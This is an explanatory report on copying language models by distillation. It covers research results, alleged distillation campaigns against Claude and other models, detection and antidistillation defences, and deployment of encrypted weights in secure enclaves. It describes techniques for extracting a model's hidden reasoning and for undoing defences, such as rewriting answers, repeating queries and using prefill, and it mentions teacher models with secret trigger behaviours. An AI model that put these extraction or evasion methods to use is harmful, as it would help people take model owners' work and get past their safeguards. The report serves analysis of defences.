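More recent work has copied the worked reasoning of stronger models. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected a Google Gemini model's worked answers to about 59,000 questions and chose 1,000 that were difficult and varied. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on those 1,000, which took 26 minutes on 16 NVIDIA H100 chips. Fine-tuning raised Qwen's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools, from 26.7% to 50.0%, compared with 60.0% for the Gemini model. It also raised Qwen's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 49.0% to 56.6%.

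Only about half of the 1,000 answers were correct, so the student probably learned how to work through a problem rather than new facts. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen could already reason because its original training included a great deal of reasoning, and that the 1,000 examples only activated the ability.

A thousand examples chosen at random gave only 36.7% on the AIME, compared with 50.0% for the 1,000 selected examples and 53.3% for all 59,000. The competition has just 30 problems, so the difference between 50.0% and 53.3% is a single problem. The seller would have seen about 59,000 queries, not 1,000, because the 1,000 examples were selected from the full set. Even so, the 1,000 examples are fewer than the 2,400 questions in the insurer's trial. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) distinguishes a copier's query budget, the total number of calls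 it makes, from its data budget, the number of different prompts it has.

### Style, narrow skills and general ability

Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether training a model on another model's answers gives it the other model's abilities. That year, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the fine-tuned models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. To check, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained their own copies for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Paid raters judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the copies did no better than the open models they started from, and sometimes did worse.

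The raters had been responding to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also used one 13% of the time, and the best-trained copy did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT also used a list 83% of the time. The copies sounded as confident as ChatGPT, and training on its answers had also taught them to avoid toxic language. Raters without expert knowledge often didn't notice when the confident answers were wrong.

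Copying narrow skills gave a different result. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a copy on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to one kind of factual question, it became much better at those questions. The table compares this result with the others by the share of the gap between the starting score and the original model's score that each copy closed, which is (copy − start) / (original − start). For BERT, the starting score is the score from always giving the more common answer. The last two rows are from DeepSeek's distillation of its own reasoning model, R1, into Qwen2.5-32B, and use the same starting scores as s1.

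| Copy and test | Answers used in training | Start | Copy | Original | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, yes-or-no questions | 9,427 | 62.1 | 66.8 | 76.1 | 34% |
| BERT, yes-or-no questions | 471,350 | 62.1 | 72.7 | 76.1 | 76% |
| LLaMA 13B trained on general chats, factual questions | About 100,000 | 20 | 15 | 31 | None; it got worse |
| LLaMA 13B trained on factual questions, factual questions | 6,000 | 20 | 27 | 31 | 64% |
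| s1, competition maths | 1,000 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on R1, competition maths | 800,000 | 26.7 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on R1, graduate science | 800,000 | 49.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 58% |

The 2023 study and s1 reached different results under different conditions. Qwen2.5-32B was a much stronger starting point than LLaMA 13B, and Gudibande and colleagues found in the 2023 study that a better starting model helped more than extra imitation data. Gemini's answers also included the reasoning, while most of the ChatGPT answers were ordinary chat. The 2023 result is therefore a poor guide to what a rival could gain today from a model that shows its reasoning.

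The size of the student model still limits how much it can copy. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, compares the models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. The 32-billion-weight version scored 72.6% on the AIME, the 7-billion version 55.5% and the 1.5-billion version 28.9%. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could have the same broad abilities.

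General ability is harder to copy than any one skill, and the evidence on how well it can be copied is weaker. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation lets a company reach similar broad ability with several times less computing, but probably not ten times less. One of its examples is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of how Olmo 3 was trained, so Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as an upper limit on the effect of distillation.

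The volume of data needed is also larger. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* analyses the campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026. It calls DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges negligible, though that is 150 times the size of the s1 training set. s1 needed less data because it aimed at one skill that its model nearly had already. The other two companies' exchanges might have come to 150 to 400 billion tokens, which Interconnects thinks could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of a model's training. Olmo 3 used a set of 20 billion tokens at that stage.

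Interconnects also argues that the best models now depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever worked. The attempts have to be the model's own, so a rival can't buy them from a seller. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, similarly describes distilled data as mostly a way to get started, with the big gains coming from reinforcement learning afterwards.

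Training on a model's answers alone won't give a rival an equal model, but the answers may be worth more to a rival that can continue the training. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that small models trained by distillation and then reinforcement learning did better than those trained by either method alone. The 2023 study, like most, stopped after imitation, so it may understate how good a well-equipped rival's model would be.

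A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true until a few months earlier and gives the cybersecurity skills of GLM 5.1, a Chinese model, as a counter-example. His example shows that a model accused of distillation can be better than its supposed teacher in at least one area, but, as with Kimi K3, outsiders can't tell how much the distillation contributed.

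A stronger model isn't always a better teacher. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) compared many pairs of teachers and students and found that teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion weights often produced worse students than QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion. A rival might therefore learn as much from a model it can download for free as from an expensive one behind an API. The seller's loss is what a rival learns from the seller's model beyond what a free one could teach it. That may be small for school mathematics, where many good teachers exist, and large for a skill that only the seller's model has.

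### What a similar score can hide

A copy that matches the original on one test may have lost other properties. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) compares distillation to a projection, which keeps some features of an object and drops others. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that student models can perform well while their predictions differ substantially from the teacher's, and that distillation can change a model's social biases without changing its test scores. A bank that bought a cheap imitation of a lending model could therefore get one that has similar accuracy but treats applicants differently than the original does.

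What a copy learns also depends on what the API returns. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes teacher models that refused to answer whenever the prompt contained a secret trigger. Students trained on the teachers' text picked up little of this behaviour, while students trained on logits could pick up much more. Yet some of the teachers' performance on ordinary tests passed to the students even when the text was only sequences of numbers. A seller who plants a secret behaviour in its model to trace copies therefore can't rely on finding it in a copy trained on text.

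Logits may matter less for larger students. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) trained students to match a teacher's probabilities as well as its answers. A student with 0.6 billion weights gained 4.3 points on olympiad mathematics and one with 1.7 billion gained 2.6. One with 4 billion gained nothing, even though it still got more than half of the problems wrong.

These differences make it hard to say how easy copying is in general. Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers on copying models' behaviour, 47 of them about image classifiers, and concluded that only a small fraction of the image attacks could be compared with one another. Few papers clearly described what the attacker was supposed to know. Some attackers had the seller's original training data while others had no real data, and some saw probabilities while others saw only categories. Earlier work had also overlooked the advantage of starting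 from a pre-trained model, which was decisive for BERT and s1. A claim that someone copied a model for $50 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what data the attacker had, what outputs they saw and what model they started from.

A seller can get a more useful answer by testing its own model. It can fine-tune the best open model a rival could start from on a few thousand answers from its own API, then measure accuracy and fidelity on the tasks its customers pay for. It should repeat the test with more answers to see where the gains level off, then train the same open model on answers from a free teacher. If the second student is just as good, a rival can get little from the seller's answers that it couldn't get elsewhere.

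## Detecting and limiting copying through the API

If a rival could learn a lot from a model's answers, the seller can make those answers harder to collect or less useful for training. Much of what outsiders know about the people who copy models this way comes from Anthropic. In the campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax that Anthropic reported in February 2026, the average fraudulent account made only about 670 exchanges. If Anthropic had capped every account at 500 exchanges, the three companies would have needed about 32,000 accounts instead of 24,000. The same cap would have stopped the insurer a fifth of the way through its 2,400-question trial.

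Proxy services, which resell access to Claude in places where Anthropic doesn't sell it, supply these accounts in bulk. The services open accounts on Anthropic's API and on cloud platforms, and replace any that Anthropic closes. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

The campaigns have since grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, more than nine times the 16 million in its February report. For some campaigns, Anthropic gave the number of both exchanges and accounts.

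| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | 670 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | Up to 860 in a day |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | At least 770,000 | 273 | At least 2,800 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 270 |
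| Moonshot, ten days of relayed requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 55 |

The Moonshot row reflects an unusual arrangement in which, according to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model, and saved some of the exchanges for training.

### The US accusation and China's reply

In an April 2026 memorandum quoted by Lawfare, the White House accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a more detailed accusation on 8 September in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad) had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since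 at least late 2024. The companies allegedly sent requests through the sellers' own APIs, cloud providers, proxy services and aggregators, which pass requests on to many companies' models and hide details about the user. They also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share, and used software that switched to another route when a seller blocked one.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic said it matched IP addresses, payment methods, timing and request metadata, and that in Moonshot's case the metadata fitted the public profiles of senior staff. But the records are private, and Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because it argues that distillation strengthens the case for the chip export controls it supports.

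The agencies gave less support for their two strongest claims. They inferred from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development, but that scale doesn't show how much the models gained. They also judged that the Chinese government probably knew, but the advisory's section on attribution doesn't explain why they think so.

The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 not until August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

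China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless the next day. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry describes distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, and accuses the United States of double standards, saying American companies distil Chinese models. It also objects to the geographical restrictions in American companies' terms and threatens countermeasures. The four companies contacted for AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) did not immediately respond.

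The counter-accusation has some support. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. But many leading Chinese models are open, so an American company can use them without a false identity. The ministry's statement doesn't mention the fake accounts and stolen payment cards that Anthropic described, which are the main difference between the two practices.

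### Identity checks and limits on use

A seller can ask customers to prove who they are. Anthropic requires this when it sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, and closes accounts that fail the check. It has also tightened verification for education, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters used most.

No one has published a figure for how many copiers such checks stop, but the known cases suggest that the checks mainly delay them. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform serving virologists in unsupported countries, but the operator returned within days. Checks don't help against stolen API keys, because the account belongs to a real customer who has already passed them.

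Customer checks require honest customers to hand over documents, and some, such as students, may not have the ones a seller expects. A seller with 50 business customers can check them all for almost nothing, but one with a million accounts will probably check only the suspicious ones.

Rate limits raise the number of accounts a copier needs. If Anthropic had allowed each account 100 exchanges a day, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts on its busiest day. That would have been an obstacle, but one proxy network already ran 20,000 accounts. The limit would have had no effect on Moonshot's relay, whose accounts averaged fewer than six requests a day. The limit would also have interrupted many honest programmers, because a coding agent can make 100 requests in an afternoon.

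### Withholding part of the answer

Many sellers now withhold logits, which can reveal a model's last layer. Anthropic has also removed prefill, which lets a customer write the first words of the model's answer, from Claude models starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Honest customers used prefill to keep answers in a fixed format, and used the probabilities computed from logits to see how confident a model was.

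OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also show a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. This should make the answers less useful to a copier, because worked reasoning is the most valuable training material. Javaheri and colleagues tested this protection by having a weak open model write out plausible full reasoning from a stronger model's summaries. They trained a small Llama model on the result and compared it with a copy trained on the real reasoning. The copy trained on rebuilt reasoning did worse after distillation, but there was essentially no gap on the harder maths tests once both copies had gone through reinforcement learning. The results were similar when the teachers were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

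All the students had three billion weights or fewer and learned only maths, so the result may not hold for a large laboratory's model. But a useful summary has to contain the main steps, which are also what a copier needs.

Copiers also try to extract the model's hidden reasoning. Anthropic describes one company that sent over 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way to make Claude reveal it. Almost all failed, but the company used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved the coded reference to the reasoning that Claude's API returns, then got Claude to convert it back into text in a new session. Since Fable 5.1, Anthropic has stopped new API accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation that contains hidden reasoning, because copiers use such edits to expose it. This also takes some control away from honest developers. Showing only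 a summary of the reasoning makes it harder for users to check how the model reached its answer, but it also reduces the risk of the model revealing passwords it has memorised.

### Spotting accounts that work together

A single request from someone copying a model can look ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain the reasoning behind each insight. The prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and synchronized their requests. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to Anthropic's latest model within 24 hours of the model's release.

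Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists the warning signs in the joint advisory:

- use around the clock, without the idle periods a person would have
- new subscriptions that reach their maximum almost at once
- an unusual balance between subscription and API use
- coordinated behaviour across a pool of accounts
- sudden changes in identifying metadata

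Each of these patterns can have an innocent explanation. A company that processes documents overnight has no idle periods, and a keen programmer may use up a new subscription on the first day. The insurer's trial consists of 2,400 variations on one prompt about one narrow subject, which is close to Anthropic's description of a distillation attack.

Signs that link many accounts are more convincing, because hundreds of strangers rarely share a payment card. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one. Javaheri and colleagues also think such defences are more promising than changes to individual answers, but they believe companies currently detect campaigns only in hindsight. Anthropic did catch MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but MiniMax had already collected millions of exchanges.

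The seller also needs access to the requests. The virologists' platform sent traffic through a service that promised not to keep any data, which hid the content. A seller that makes this promise to its business customers has to rely on metadata or on checks that run as each request arrives.

Sellers can detect more copying by sharing what they find. Alibaba's second pool of accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a seller that identifies a proxy network used by one company may expose several others. Sharing can also stop a copier from moving to a less protected seller. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up extracting cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable because of its safeguards, then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which it thought had weaker safeguards.

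The agencies suggest that sellers share IP addresses, domains, query volumes and timing patterns. Anthropic says that other companies' observations corroborated some of its attributions, but there is no public estimate of how many campaigns have been stopped by sharing. If one seller wrongly suspects an honest customer, sharing can lead other sellers to suspect that customer too.

### Most flagged accounts may be innocent

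Suppose that 1,000 of a seller's 1,000,000 accounts are copying its model. Its detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts. It flags 900 copiers and 9,990 honest customers, so only about 8% of the 10,890 flagged accounts are guilty. In general, the guilty share is

rs / (rs + (1 − r)f),

where r is the share of all accounts that are copying, s is the share of copiers the detector catches, and f is the share of honest accounts it wrongly flags. The guilty share is low here because honest accounts outnumber copiers by 999 to one. The table keeps s at 90% and changes the other two numbers.

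| Copying accounts per million | Honest accounts wrongly flagged | All flagged accounts | Guilty share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10,890 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,899 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 90% |
| 24,000 | 1% | 31,360 | 69% |

Anthropic and the agencies haven't given error rates for their methods in these reports, so a seller can't assume that its own detector belongs in the better rows of the table. Running a second check on the flagged accounts can raise the share that are copiers. If the second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, 810 copiers and about 100 honest customers would remain, so 89% of those left would be copiers. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because the insurer's repetitive questions would probably look suspicious both times.

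The seller's response to a flagged account should depend on the share of flagged accounts that belong to copiers. At 8%, asking every flagged customer for identification is reasonable, since the 9,990 honest ones each lose only a few minutes. Closing every flagged account would cut off 11 honest customers for each copier.

### Altering answers without telling the customer

The agencies advise sellers to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. Help Net Security's summary mentions varying responses, shortening the reasoning, mixing styles and sending suspects to a weaker model without telling them. A seller that has confirmed a customer is distilling its model can also alter the answers without notice. Sellers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model's behaviour changes.

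The argument for secretly spoiling a copier's answers, instead of banning the account, is that a ban warns the copier. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, point out that a banned copier switches to another account, while one that receives spoiled answers keeps paying for the data and finds out only after training on it.

But if only 8% of flagged accounts are copying the model, most of the customers who get the degraded answers are honest. A law firm could pay full price for a weaker model and act on its advice without ever having the chance to object.

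The copiers are also more likely than law firms to notice altered answers. NSA, CISA and FBI report that the Chinese companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures, and few law firms do. Even correctly flagging an account can harm innocent people, because proxy networks also carry ordinary customers' requests. If Anthropic had altered its answers to Moonshot's relay accounts, it would have harmed people who thought they were using Kimi.

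Silently altering responses is therefore hard to defend when a customer is only suspected of copying, although the agencies recommend it in that case. It is easier to justify for a confirmed campaign whose accounts are used only for the copier's own requests. For everyone else, a visible identity check gives honest customers a way to clear themselves.

Sellers can also change the answers that all customers receive. Differential privacy adds controlled noise to a model's outputs so that each answer reveals less, but stronger protection makes the model less accurate. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* reports that leaked source code showed Anthropic's API silently adding decoy descriptions of non-existent tools to some requests from its coding program. Refusing to answer questions in a dangerous field seems to have worked better, since Anthropic credits Fable's cybersecurity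 safeguards with driving Zhipu away. However, this also denies answers to honest security researchers.

### Answers that resist training

Some researchers have tried to make text that people can use but models can't learn much from. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this by adjusting the seller's model each time it chooses a token. They add a score Δ that favours tokens likely to be bad training data:

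probability of a token ∝ exp(log p / τ + λΔ)

Here p is the probability that the seller's model gives the token, τ is the temperature, and λ sets the strength of the defence.

The seller doesn't know which model the copier will train, so it uses a small open model, called a proxy, to calculate Δ. Training on a token changes the proxy's weights in the direction that makes that token more likely. If the same change makes the proxy worse at maths, for example, the token is bad training data. Testing every token in the vocabulary this way would be far too slow, but the calculation works in reverse. The seller copies the proxy and moves the copy's weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at maths. A token gets a positive Δ if the copy gives it a higher probability than the original does. Each new token then requires only one run of the original proxy and one of the copy.

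For example, at a temperature of 1, the seller's model might give one token a probability of 60% and another 40%. If the first token's Δ score is −1, the second's is +1, and λ is 0.2, both probabilities become about 50%. A larger λ makes the text less useful for training a copy, but also makes the model choose worse tokens for honest customers.

In the original experiments, the defence lowered a copy's score below its score without distillation, while the seller's model still got 70% of the test questions right. Raising the temperature, which also makes answers less useful for training, had the same effect only when the seller's model got just 20% right. On school maths problems, a 20% loss of accuracy for the seller's model came with a loss of about 40% for the copy. Few customers would accept that 20% loss, and the seller also has to pay for the extra computing and memory.

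*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, from ETH Zurich, repeated the experiment with a slightly more determined copier. The altered answers often contained repeated passages, and deleting these brought the copy back above its score without distillation. When the copier could also ask twice as many questions as it had prompts, the copy recovered almost all its accuracy at the defence's three weakest settings. A seller can't easily forbid repeated questions, because honest customers also need them to get correct answers from a weakened model. If the API offered prefill, which lets the customer write the start of an answer, one fixed first word undid most of the defence at every setting that left the seller's model reasonably accurate.

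Javaheri and colleagues continued training the copies with reinforcement learning. They used three strengths of the defence, which cut the accuracy of the seller's model by 10%, 30% and 86%. The copies trained on answers from the two weaker settings caught up with one trained on normal answers, and beat a model that had only reinforcement learning. The strongest setting still harmed the copy, but it also made the seller's model useless as a teacher or a product.

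Later methods try to affect honest customers less. DOGe, also from 2025, fine-tunes the seller's model instead of adjusting each token, which removes the delay but weakens the model and requires retraining to change the setting. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) treats both methods as special cases of one problem, in which the seller chooses the permitted changes to its answers that most harm a range of possible student models. It also accounts for how easily a copier could detect the changes.

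Ngo and Chattopadhyay change the style of the answers without using a proxy, and only for flagged accounts. They compared the internal activations of Google's open model Gemma 3 12B when it answered normally and when they told it to use one of four styles: thinking aloud, wandering off the subject, starting down a wrong path, or using heavy jargon. Adding the average difference for a style to the activations makes the model write in that style without instructions. A secret key picks a style for each request, so the copier sees no consistent pattern.

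Copies trained on the mixed styles lost roughly 6% to 12% of their accuracy on two maths tests, while the seller's model lost little. The effect on multiple-choice tests was much smaller. One copy trained only on answers with digressions lost up to 32% on school maths problems, yet the seller's model scored higher in that style than in any of the others. This is encouraging because it shows that correct answers can still be poor training data.

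But a copier can use another language model to remove the odd style. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay had a 14-billion-weight open model rewrite the answers in plain prose, copies learned from them easily, and some of the most damaging styles became the most useful for training because they contained more detail. The defence had a clear effect only when it altered at least 75% of the training answers, and made little difference at 50% or below. A detector that misses half the copier's accounts would therefore give little protection, while still altering answers for the honest customers it wrongly flags. The researchers didn't measure the harm to those customers.

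### What these defences miss

Some copiers never send the seller a request. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from vendors who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' applications. Some proxy services also save their customers' conversations to sell. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to set up its own proxy service, which offered only American models, apparently to collect users' conversations with them.

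Tom's Hardware considers copying through bought conversations especially hard to stop because the conversations come from legitimate users. These users' accounts show no coordination or unusual volume, and the questions are varied because real people asked them. The conversations may also be better training data than a copier's own prompts, since they show what customers want.

Copiers can also use a model as a judge instead of a teacher. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and Zhipu used it to score and filter training data. A rival's model can then learn from its own attempts through reinforcement learning, with Claude scoring them. Hiding the reasoning does little to prevent this, because the copier needs only a grade. The requests also look much like those of an honest company that uses Claude to check its customer service replies.

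A seller can forbid its resellers and application partners to sell logs, but it can enforce the ban only if it discovers the sale. Of the defences described here, only those applied to every customer still protect a conversation after its log is sold. If the customer saw only a summary of the reasoning, the buyer of the log gets only that summary. Antidistillation sampling would also protect a sold log, but only if the seller gave every customer the weaker answers.

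## Running encrypted weights on a customer's servers

A seller can limit queries and close suspicious accounts only while it runs the model itself. If a hospital has to run the model on its own servers, the seller must deliver the weights, and it will want to encrypt them. Ordinary encryption protects the weights in transit and on the hospital's disks, but not while the model runs, because the processor needs the decrypted weights to do the calculations.

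Homomorphic encryption would let a server run a model without decrypting its weights, but it is not yet fast enough for large models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The server's memory therefore holds the weights in readable form for as long as the service runs. On an ordinary server, an administrator can copy that memory to a disk and take the model.

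Confidential computing keeps the readable copy of the weights inside a secure enclave, whose memory even the server's operating system can't read. The hardware also disables debugging tools inside the enclave and can sign a report of the software running there. In AI servers the enclave is often a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one. The software that runs virtual machines can normally read everything inside them, but two server processor features, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, prevent this by encrypting the virtual machine's memory.

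Most of a model's arithmetic happens on GPUs, which are separate chips, so the protection has to cover them too. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) says NVIDIA introduced this protection with its Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) explains that hardware firewalls isolate a region of the GPU's memory from the rest of the machine. The virtual machine encrypts the weights before sending them to the GPU, which decrypts them inside that region. The weights are then readable in the GPU's cores and memory, so their secrecy depends on the firewalls.

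### From the seller's files to the first answer

In June 2026 NVIDIA updated *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, a reference architecture for other companies to build from. It assumes that they buy NVIDIA's GPUs.

In this design, the seller first encrypts the weights at its office with one key. It usually encrypts that key with a second key, which stays in a key manager, a service that uses keys on request without revealing them. To change the second key, the seller only has to re-encrypt the 32-byte first key instead of a terabyte of weights.

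The seller also signs the model by computing a hash of every file and putting one digital signature on the list of hashes, as NVIDIA does for the models in its catalogue. The software in the enclave has to check the weights against this list. Tinfoil's *Model weights*, a guide from a company that runs models in enclaves, explains that attestation covers the code and settings present when the enclave starts, while the weights usually load from disk later. Without a separate check, an enclave could pass attestation and then load a different model.

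Next, the seller builds the guest image, the file from which the virtual machine starts. It contains an operating system, the inference software and a program that collects the evidence for attestation. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* specifies an image with no remote login and no root shell, the command line that would give someone full control of the machine. The seller registers the image's hash as an approved value and sends the encrypted weights and the image to the hospital. The remaining steps, from NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, take place there:

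1. The hospital's staff turn on confidential mode and start the virtual machine. The hardware hashes its firmware, operating system and launch settings, and these hashes are its measurements.
2. A program called the verifier sends the virtual machine a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
3. The virtual machine collects evidence about itself from the processor and the GPU, bound to that nonce.
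4. The verifier checks the evidence and compares the measurements with the approved values.
5. The key broker, which answers requests for the key manager, confirms who is asking and that the verifier approved, then sends the key.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts accepting requests.

The nonce stops a hospital administrator from recording an approved machine's evidence and replaying it later from a modified one. An administrator might also forward fresh evidence from an approved machine and try to collect the weights key on another. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design prevents this by having the enclave create a temporary key pair and put the public key in its signed report. The key manager encrypts the weights key with that public key, so only the enclave that produced the report can decrypt it.

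The GPU signs its part of the evidence with a private key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture and never exposes to software. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so it adds no delay to individual requests.

The seller can test all this at the hospital before putting anything valuable at risk. The tests in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* first release a worthless sample key to an approved machine. The testers then change one thing at a time, such as the image, a launch setting or the GPU's mode, and check that the machine no longer gets the key. Even changing the number of virtual processors should make the key release fail.

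### Who controls what

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three parties: the model owner, the data owner and the service provider, which wants to assure the other two that it can't read their secrets. In the security analysis, each party treats the others as possible attackers. A hospital that runs the model in its own building is both the data owner and the service provider, so the seller faces one customer with the powers of both roles.

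NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work among seven parties.

| Party | Controls | Trusted for | Not trusted with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | Weights, guest image, encryption, rules for releasing the key | Defining the approved software and protecting the model | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and operational logs |
| Enterprise data owner | Rules about data, users and how long to keep records | Deciding what data may enter and what the service may log | Unencrypted weights, keys, the model's internals |
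| Platform operator | Physical server, firmware updates, network, storage, monitoring | Keeping the service available and launching it correctly | Unencrypted weights, keys, decrypted memory |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Attestation program, measurement tools, GPU support | A correct implementation, and patches | Working model keys, unless it openly runs the key service |
| Application developer | Gateway, user interface, handling of prompts | Following the data owner's rules | Unencrypted weights and the provider's keys |
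| Key-release authority | Approved values, release rules, key manager | Enforcing the rules and keeping an audit record | Administering the server or virtual machine, by default |
| End user | Prompts, files, images | Sending permitted inputs | The model's internals or administrative control |

The last column is accurate only if the parties are separate. If the hospital also runs the key service, it is the data owner, the platform operator and the key-release authority, and only its internal rules prevent its administrators from obtaining the key.

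NVIDIA designed the system to stop a server administrator from reading the virtual machine's memory, copying readable weights from disk or attaching debugging tools. It also lists what the system doesn't protect against:

- a malicious guest image from the model provider
- flaws in the inference software inside the virtual machine
- an application that records people's prompts
- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key service
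- side channels, which are indirect clues to a secret, such as timing or power use
- physical attack on the machine
- an operator who turns the machine off, blocks its network or refuses to start it

Attestation verifies that the approved inference software is running, but it can't detect bugs in that software. If a bug lets a user run code inside the virtual machine by sending a malformed request, that code can read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore advise leaving every unnecessary program, library and network port out of the image.

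Physical attack is the most worrying threat for a seller whose customer owns the building, yet security models in the industry commonly exclude it. Cohere's *Security Model*, which covers the language-model company's encrypted service, excludes power analysis and probing of the chips. It also warns that an observer may still learn the timing and size of requests. Researchers have shown that physical attacks on confidential-computing chips work, so excluding them leaves a real risk.

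These gaps also keep NVIDIA's design below the highest security levels, SL4 and SL5. RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for both levels, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic note three conditions: the enclave must resist physical attack, the key that encrypts the weights must be created and stored inside an enclave, and the code must be fixed in advance, audited and signed. NVIDIA's design leaves physical attack out of its threat model, and in its standard sequence the provider uploads the keys to a key manager on the customer's premises. A developer would have to add a good deal to the design to reach SL4.

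### Where to keep the key

The hospital already has the encrypted weights, so their safety depends on where the key is kept. NVIDIA's sequence puts the key manager in the customer's building, with the seller's rules loaded into it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against this arrangement because, if only software enforces the rules, anyone other than the model owner who controls the key manager can technically decrypt the weights. In that case, a hospital administrator with full control of the key manager's computer could decrypt them without attacking the enclave.

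A seller could keep the key manager in its own account with a cloud company. This is convenient, but a thief who took over an administrator's login could change the rules to give himself access. The seller could instead run a key manager on its own machine, but it would have to write the code that checks attestation reports, and a mistake in that code could approve a fake enclave. The third option Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe is to put the key manager inside the enclave, so the key never leaves it, but some kinds of enclave have no permanent storage for a key.

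Fortanix supplies the key and attestation services in NVIDIA's example and can run them online or on the customer's premises. According to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, the provider should control the rules for the model key while the customer controls infrastructure and availability. An outside key service suits a seller that doesn't trust the customer, as long as the customer's administrators have no rights over it. The hospital will probably want the key service in its own building, so that it can restart the model during an internet outage.

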